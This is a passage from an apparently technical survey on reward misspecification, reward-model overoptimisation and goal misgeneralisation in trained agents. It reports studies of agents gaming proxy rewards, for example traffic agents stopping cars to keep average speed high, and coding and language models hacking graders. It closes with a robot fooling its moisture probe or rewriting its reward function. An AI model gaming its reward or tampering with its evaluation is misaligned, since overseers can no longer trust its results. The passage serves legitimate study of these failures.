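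If optimising the proxy settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one that the proxy rewards. The agent lowers the omitted attributes only because they use resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, it may reach the best possible total, 20, with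 all four at 5. But it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

Under the paper's main theorem, the agent eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that the minimum possible value of an attribute omitted from the proxy is low enough. The theorem applies when, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states above that level is bounded, a condition called compactness. This holds, for example, when each attribute gives diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses.

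In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that compactness is too weak and too strong. Suppose value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can go below zero, and the proxy is happiness alone. The agent ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of about 4.25. This is worse than where it began if it started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but slightly better if it started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, although compactness holds in both cases. The theorem therefore shows that proxy optimisation would be disastrous if the minimum values were low, which they may not be.

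The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Neth maps the same sum of happiness and beauty to values between 0 and 1. The order of the states doesn't change and the agent still ends up in the same corner, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Optimising the proxy to its limit must then leave the world worse than it is now. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, whereas compactness depends on a numerical scale of value. Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it clarifies that the two sides need to argue about whether any gain in what the proxy measures could make up for losing the omitted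 feature entirely.

Other objections concern the model itself. It assumes that one function can weigh all dimensions of value against each other and that the agent causes every change in the world, and it leaves out uncertainty. It also describes only the end of the process, not how soon the harm arrives. Neth grants that optimising a proxy may do good in the short run.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding constant the attributes that the proxy omits, or letting people revise the proxy as priorities change. Neth replies that both fixes require measuring the things that were too hard to measure in the first place. He instead suggests stopping optimisation when outcomes get worse, which requires someone to detect the decline.

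### Sudden failure in more capable agents

Failure is harder to notice if the damage comes all at once. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a concept by the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road. They then trained agents with networks of different sizes, varying the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

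In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell abruptly, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived.

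Pan and colleagues also found that true reward fell when they increased capability in ways other than model size, through longer training in Riverraid, finer control of acceleration in traffic, and more testing for infections in the COVID simulation. In most cases the proxy and true rewards were strongly positively correlated, even in the trained agents, so a strong correlation did not prevent the failure.

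Some of the five failures are more alarming than others. In the COVID task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It failed because the true reward also counted the political damage of acting before the public saw an emergency. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which scored worse because the true reward was based on the patient's expected bill. The traffic case is a much clearer example of an agent defeating the purpose of its task. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally did better by both measures.

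Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector in their main comparison scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

Those agents were small networks trained from scratch. Later experiments with language models also found thresholds, but no general rule that greater capability makes hacking worse. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a scale threshold in one coding environment, where visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed measurable signs of modelling the flawed evaluator. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one small model against graders with known biases. Hacking began at very different times depending on the bias, and in two settings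 it never began.

*SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found. Among coding agents, stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had some gap. The two results are not directly comparable, because *SpecBench* tested finished models, while Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the flawed reward. A simple explanation for both could be that greater ability helps a model find loopholes and also do the work properly.

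In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models solved problems legitimately for a while and then returned to hacking. On easier problems, one of two small models never relapsed. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both relapsed sooner. The balance between reward from legitimate solutions and reward from hacking seems to matter more than ability alone.

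### The curve of rise and fall

Also in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as training against a learned proxy continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had the gold model compare pairs of answers and used its choices to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

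They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far the result had moved from the original language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give each answer than the old one. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

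best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The score starts at zero, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The α term describes the early gain and the β term the later loss. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero when d = 4. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results up to n = 60,000.

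Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the true score to answers unlike those used to train the proxy. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true at lengths absent from its training data. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, selecting for high proxy scores still raises the true score, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

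Larger proxy models gave better gold scores, and those scores declined less. The size of the language model being optimised hardly mattered. Gold scores peaked at almost the same distance for the versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This contrasts with the traffic agents, but Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. Their set-up also leaves out any difference between what human judges choose and what they want.

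*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning version of the formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

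√min(log M, K)

Optimising a stand-in reward amounts to picking the best answer from a pool. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling on true reward by only about 41 per cent. Moving further from the original model than log M justifies brings no more true reward and risks a decline. This square-root law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

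*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that when an agent optimises an imperfect proxy, the true reward can rise and then fall, but it can also improve steadily, fall immediately, or fall and then improve. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), as a model trained on legal reasoning, its proxy reward for surface features such as citations climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while its true reward stayed near zero.

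### Staying near a trusted policy

Proxies tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, so developers often penalise the agent for moving away from a trusted policy. For language models, they usually subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and the trusted one. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this penalty helped no more than stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

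*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out what kind of penalty gives a guarantee. Its definition of a proxy is based on how designers choose one. Someone who uses average speed to measure traffic flow is thinking of ordinary drivers, among whom higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as human-like driving. It calls the proxy hackable if optimising it fully can give less true reward than the base policy. This standard is much more forgiving than that of Skalse and colleagues, because it requires only that the agent do no worse than the base policy.

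To derive the guarantee, rescale both rewards so that under the base policy each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call them Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is Z̃ − rZ, which has variance 1 − r². A new policy visits states and takes actions with different frequencies, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much this can change the average of any quantity. The change is at most the quantity's standard deviation times √χ², where

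χ² = Σ (new frequency − base frequency)² / base frequency

is the chi-squared divergence, summed over all pairs of state and action. Applying this limit to Z̃ − rZ and rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. The designer can therefore train the agent on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a heavier penalty for a weaker correlation.

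Chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy far more than KL divergence does. Suppose the new policy spends a tenth of its time on something that the base policy does 1 per cent of the time. If we treat everything else as a single alternative, the KL divergence is 0.14 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.82. If the base policy does it only 0.01 per cent of the time, the KL divergence rises to 0.60 and the chi-squared divergence to about 100.

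The penalty must also compare how often the policies reach each state, not only how they act once there. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, each action is almost identical to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) at each method's best penalty strength.

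| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
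| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, optimising the proxy with the chi-squared penalty did better than the base policy, while optimising the proxy alone did worse. But choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. The strength can instead be set from r, as the theory suggests, but estimating r still requires at least some measurements of true reward under the base policy.

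The penalty also gives up some of the improvement that training could have brought. In traffic and insulin dosing, the penalised agent achieved about 85 per cent of the gain over the base policy that training on the true reward produced. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved only about 11 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any imperfect correlation, there are environments in which a better policy exists but the guarantee can ensure only that the agent does no worse than the base policy.

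Nobody can calculate the divergence between state frequencies directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network alongside the agent to estimate it. The guarantee also covers only policies that do things the base policy sometimes does. If the best way to run a motorway involves a manoeuvre that no driver in the base policy makes, an agent that stays within the guarantee can't discover it.

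## When the reward is right but the agent learns another goal

A better reward function would have gotten the boat to race and the bicycle to reach its destination, but it would not have helped the robot that pours water on an empty corner. That robot already had the right reward, but it could still learn the wrong goal because the plant never moved during training.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem as a lemma. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some new situation the best policies for one perform very badly on the other. Training on the intended goal may then produce a capable agent that pursues the other goal. The proof describes such an agent, which performs as well as possible in training. The lemma doesn't establish how likely this is, so researchers have had to find out by experiment.

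### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

The test that Langosco and colleagues use asks whether a path τ is better explained by a goal-directed "agent" or by a "device" that optimises nothing. Nobody knows which reward function R the agent would be pursuing, or which policy d the device would be following, so each explanation is an average over all the candidates:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions R

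p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each candidate goal R. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its paths. The candidate goals can also be ranked by how well they explain the path, using the product of p(τ | R) and η(R).

A simplified version of the calculation can be done for the plant world. Suppose the robot walks eight moves, from the bottom left corner along the bottom row and then up the right-hand column. Let the "agent" pick one of the 25 squares at random as its target, then choose at random among the moves that bring it closer. It has two such moves at each step on the bottom row and only one in the right-hand column, so the path has a probability of 1/25 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/400. Let the "device" be a table that assigns each square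 one of the four directions at random. The same path then has a probability of (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. The path is about 160 times as probable under the goal-directed explanation, because a single assumption about the target accounts for all eight moves.

Langosco and colleagues ran the full calculation in a 20-by-20 grid. Their agents could make random moves at an unknown rate, and their devices reacted only to what was directly in front of them. Smaller numbers in the table indicate more probable paths.

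| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route, moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The gap of 15.9 in the second row means the goal-directed explanation is about eight million times as probable as the other. The test sorts all four cases correctly, but they were easy because the researchers generated the paths by rule to imitate each kind of behaviour, rather than taking them from trained networks. In their video-game experiments, where the calculation would be intractable, they watched the agents and proposed a goal that fitted what they did.

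### Why a proxy can be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for an agent to misgeneralise in this way. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail in other environments. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but they are not sufficient, because an agent could still learn the intended goal.

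Proxies may depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or on features that the network picks up more readily. For example, a fixed direction on the screen may be easier to learn than the appearance of a small object. Proxies may also be denser, meaning that the agent encounters them more often than it achieves the goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work by Singh and others, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. A proxy can therefore help an agent learn a task but still be the wrong thing to pursue when conditions change.

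### Coins, cheese and keys

Most of the experiments used Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates the levels. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right during training, then placed it at random in the test levels. The trained agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Through training on 100,000 different levels, it had learned to deal with new obstacles but not to seek the coin.

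When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more random placement helped further. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin in training touched it slightly more often than that. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. The agents may therefore have differed in whether they learned anything about the coin.

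In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and trained separate agents on regions of different sizes. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner had already stopped being a reliable guide to the cheese in training.

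In another version of the maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location was no longer a clue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The reward was correct in training, but it fit "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well, so whether the agent made a mistake depends on what the designer wanted.

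In the last game, the agent earns a reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Half the keys were useless, and the detours delayed its reward. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it came across keys more often than it opened chests.

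### A wall that the agent could walk through

In CoinRun, the coin was usually next to a wall at the end of the level, so an agent that ran to the end could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

The agent had trained with an actor and a critic, and the researchers checked the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through it, where the coin would normally have been.

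So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Inspecting the critic therefore may not reveal what an agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues also point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

### Following the wrong guide

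The agents in these games could not detect their mistake because the screen did not show missed rewards. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could observe its own score. It moved through a simulated three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for visiting the correct sphere next and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a bot programmed to visit the spheres in the correct order sometimes accompanied the agent. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

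The researchers then replaced the bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent's observations included each reward, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot and explore for itself.

After training, the network's parameters no longer change, so the agent can observe a penalty without learning from it. The reward is just another input, like the colour of a sphere. The guide bot had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to treat a penalty as evidence against the bot. The developers had also trained the network to predict the bot's position, which may have made the bot especially easy to follow, although they gave no reward for following it.

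Shah and colleagues contrast this with a test in which they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near one edge of the map. That is a failure of skill, and it loses few points. An agent that does nothing scores about zero, whereas a skilled agent that follows a bad guide gets a large negative score. The case is also good evidence that the problem can arise by accident, because Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that they did not design it and that it came out of earlier research on cultural transmission. Researchers produced most of the other examples deliberately, so those examples show that the effect can happen but not how often it does.

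In another of their experiments, the agent's own success put it in a situation it had rarely met in training. A small grid world contained apples, shields and monsters that chased the agent. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each encounter with a monster. If it was carrying a shield, it lost no points, and the monster and the shield both disappeared. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

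No agent in this experiment earned points for picking up shields. The short-episode agent earned points for eating apples in training, so it had some evidence about what mattered, but always preferring shields still worked well for 25 steps. Its behaviour afterwards fell between the right policy and a complete fixation on shields. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the problem.

### Whether such an agent has a goal at all

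Under the behavioural definitions, the CoinRun agent counts as pursuing a goal, because its habit of pressing "right" and jumping over whatever is in the way copes with new enemies and pits in levels it has never seen. The wall experiment gives some support to the objection that the agent has only a habit and no goal, since an agent that walks through the wall and keeps going is not trying to arrive anywhere in particular. The practical danger is the same in either case, because the agent uses its skills to get somewhere the designer didn't intend.

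A related objection is that too many goals fit the behaviour. Reaching the end of the level, touching the wall and moving right all predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels. Experiments can rule out some goals, as the permeable wall experiment ruled out touching the wall as the actor's goal, but they can't reduce the list to one. It is therefore much easier to show that an agent isn't pursuing the coin than to identify exactly what it is pursuing. The behavioural definition of Shah and colleagues allows for this.

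If an agent had nothing like a goal, its choices between unfamiliar objects might be erratic. Brown and Young (2026) tested this with 108 agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each agent in small mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had only one target, and the other 96 then trained on a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had shapes or a colour that no agent had seen in training.

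The researchers gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating, and fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between pairs of objects, so this is strong evidence that their behaviour remains coherent in new situations. It is not evidence of planning, since a network that simply moves toward some shapes more readily than others would produce the same pattern.

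### Inside the maze-solving network

Behaviour can't reveal how a network represents its goals, so *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the mouse networks trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region in the top right corner of the maze.

The researchers began with about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse came to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances in each maze, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the prediction even after the researchers allowed for the length of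 the path, which suggests that the sight of nearby cheese drew the mouse towards it.

About halfway through, the network holds its information in 128 grids of numbers, called channels. By inspecting them, the researchers found eleven in which high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced their values with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

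Mini and colleagues could steer the mouse by raising one number out of 32,768. The mouse often walked towards the spot that number represented and ignored the real cheese. They could not send it everywhere, and squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. Moving the cheese itself also worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

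These results make it hard to argue that nothing inside the network corresponds to a goal. They also complicate the description of the network as a mouse that wants the corner. The network tracked the cheese and often went to it, but it also tended to head for the corner, and the layout of the maze affected which tendency prevailed. Mini and colleagues describe this as pursuing several goals that depend on context. An agent that behaves well in one set of tests may therefore have learned both the intended goal and a proxy.

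### How earlier training affects later goals

The concept of goal misgeneralisation does not predict which of the possible goals an agent will learn, but Brown and Young's results give some clues. Their agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour, the opposite of the agent that preferred the yellow gem. Both experiments used convolutional networks, the standard type for images, so agents with such networks do not always favour colour. Brown and Young also found that after a second stage of training, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first, even when the new target lacked them.

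They explain this with a small mathematical model, in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level, here set to 1. The features share each increase in proportion to the square of their *salience*, meaning how readily the network learns them. (The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another.)

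If the salience of shape is 2 and that of colour is 1, training on a red cross gives crosses a value of 0.8 and red a value of 0.2. When the same agent then trains on a black cross, the cross already supplies 0.8, so only the remaining 0.2 is divided, with four-fifths going to the cross and one-fifth to black.

| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross |
|---|---|---|
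| Cross | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Black | 0 | 0.04 |

Black ends up with a value of 0.04, compared with the 0.20 it would have had if the agent had trained on black crosses from the start. A red cross is now worth 1.16 and a black cross 1.00, so the model predicts that the agent will prefer red crosses, its old target, to the black crosses it has just trained on.

Brown and Young's full model uses a single set of 57 adjustable numbers to predict the preferences of 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of those with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and all the agents used the same network design, learning algorithm and type of maze.

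### More varied training

The obvious remedy is to include training situations where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. In CoinRun, including such situations in two per cent of levels made a large difference. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. The sphere-visiting agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones.

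Designers have difficulty knowing what to vary. A designer who realises that the coin is always on the right can move it, but every training environment has too many constant features for anyone to list. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a person's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever the person prefers. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

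One response is to ask a language model what the training has left out. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused a maze agent's training two-thirds of the way through and showed samples of its behaviour to GPT-4 Turbo. In 80 per cent of queries, the model's response noted that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, had the model compare pairs of runs, and used these comparisons to train a new reward model for the rest of the training. This improved performance on random mazes for seven of the ten sizes of training region. It did not help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place, because the agent finished its training in the original mazes, where a penalty for going to the corner without the cheese would never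 apply.

### Training for minimax regret

Rare situations have little effect on an agent's average reward, so an agent can ignore them and still look almost perfect. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose to train for a different objective. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

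G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. *Minimax regret* training aims for the policy with the lowest maximum regret across levels. It works like a contest in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent has the most room to improve, and the agent trains on those.

Suppose the plant is in the top right corner in 99 per cent of training levels and the top left in the other 1 per cent, and that watering it earns a reward of 1, with no discounting.

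| Policy | Return, plant top right | Return, plant top left | Average return in training | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry water to the plant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry water to the top right corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Real training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average return, it may stop at the corner policy. Requiring maximum regret to be within 0.02 of its lowest possible value rules that policy out, because the robot must then water the plant at least 98 per cent of the time in both levels.

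Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both parts of this in general. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than C. In all other training levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. By Theorem 1, if at most a share ε of the training levels are distinguishing, then some policy within ε of the best average return in training pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, that policy's average return in deployment is more than βC below the best possible. The proof follows the example. The policy gets the best possible return in the other training levels and falls short by at most 1 in each distinguishing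 level, so its average shortfall in training is at most the share of distinguishing levels.

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of minimax regret comes within ε of the best possible return on every mixture of the available levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal, and so has zero regret, in every level. A policy within ε of minimax regret therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture. If the agent cannot fully see which level it is in, perhaps because the plant is hidden, there may be no policy with zero regret, and the guarantee can weaken.

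An adversary that looks for levels where the robot's regret is high avoids levels that no policy can solve. Suppose that in some levels a wall seals off the plant. Every policy has a return of 0 there, so the robot's regret is also 0. An adversary that instead picked the levels with the lowest return could choose those levels forever, and the robot would learn nothing.

### How well it works in practice

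Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary training in three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, which the agent could see more easily than the cheese. The third usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, but sometimes 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

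In the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests environments, agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy unless about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. For the cheese on the dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. So the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a safe rule of thumb.

For minimax regret, the researchers used two existing methods that store the levels with the highest estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels to create similar ones. With the cheese in the corner, every version of these methods led to the intended goal when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The best combination, ACCEL with a program that calculated the highest possible return for each level, was robust in all three worlds even when only 1 level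 in 100,000 was distinguishing.

But that program needs a complete solution to every level, which designers of realistic tasks don't have. The practical alternative estimates regret as the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests. When chests are scarce, an agent is unlikely to stumble on a very good run, so its highest return underestimates the best possible return and the level appears to offer little room for improvement. The adversary then neglects levels with few chests, which are the ones the agent needs.

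The methods also had other problems. When distinguishing levels were extremely rare, the weaker versions hardly ever came across one to store. When there were none, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Some agents that did well overall still failed to get the cheese in particular positions. In the cheese worlds, training also took about twice as long.

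Minimax regret therefore makes it less important to guess how often an unusual situation will come up, but designers still need a simulator that can produce it and a reward that is correct there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume a correct reward, but acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such corner cases. If a level contains a loophole that gives too much reward, an agent that isn't using it appears to have high regret, and the adversary could end up training the agent to exploit it.

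## Reaching a goal and producing its signal

Minimax regret training depends on a reward that is correct in every situation. Outside a simulation, the reward program has to compute the reward from observations, which an agent may be able to change without changing what the designer cares about.

### What a reward program can see

Let s be the state and O(s) the observation that reaches the reward program. Whether the robot has reached the intended goal is a fact about s, but the reward is

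r = R(O(s))

If two states give the same observation, R gives them the same reward, even if only one of them contains a watered plant. A wet probe earns 1 whether the soil is wet or dry. As long as the probe is the only input, no change to R can give these two states different rewards. An agent can therefore earn the reward through any action that makes the probe read wet, whether or not it waters the soil.

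Suppose the designer has moved the moisture probe from the drip tray into the pot. The probe may still give false readings. If damp air also makes it read "wet", the robot can wait for a foggy morning and collect the reward without touching anything. The robot could also tamper with the probe by wrapping it in a wet cloth. If it can reach the computer that calculates the reward, it could change the reward function to return 1 whatever the probe reads.

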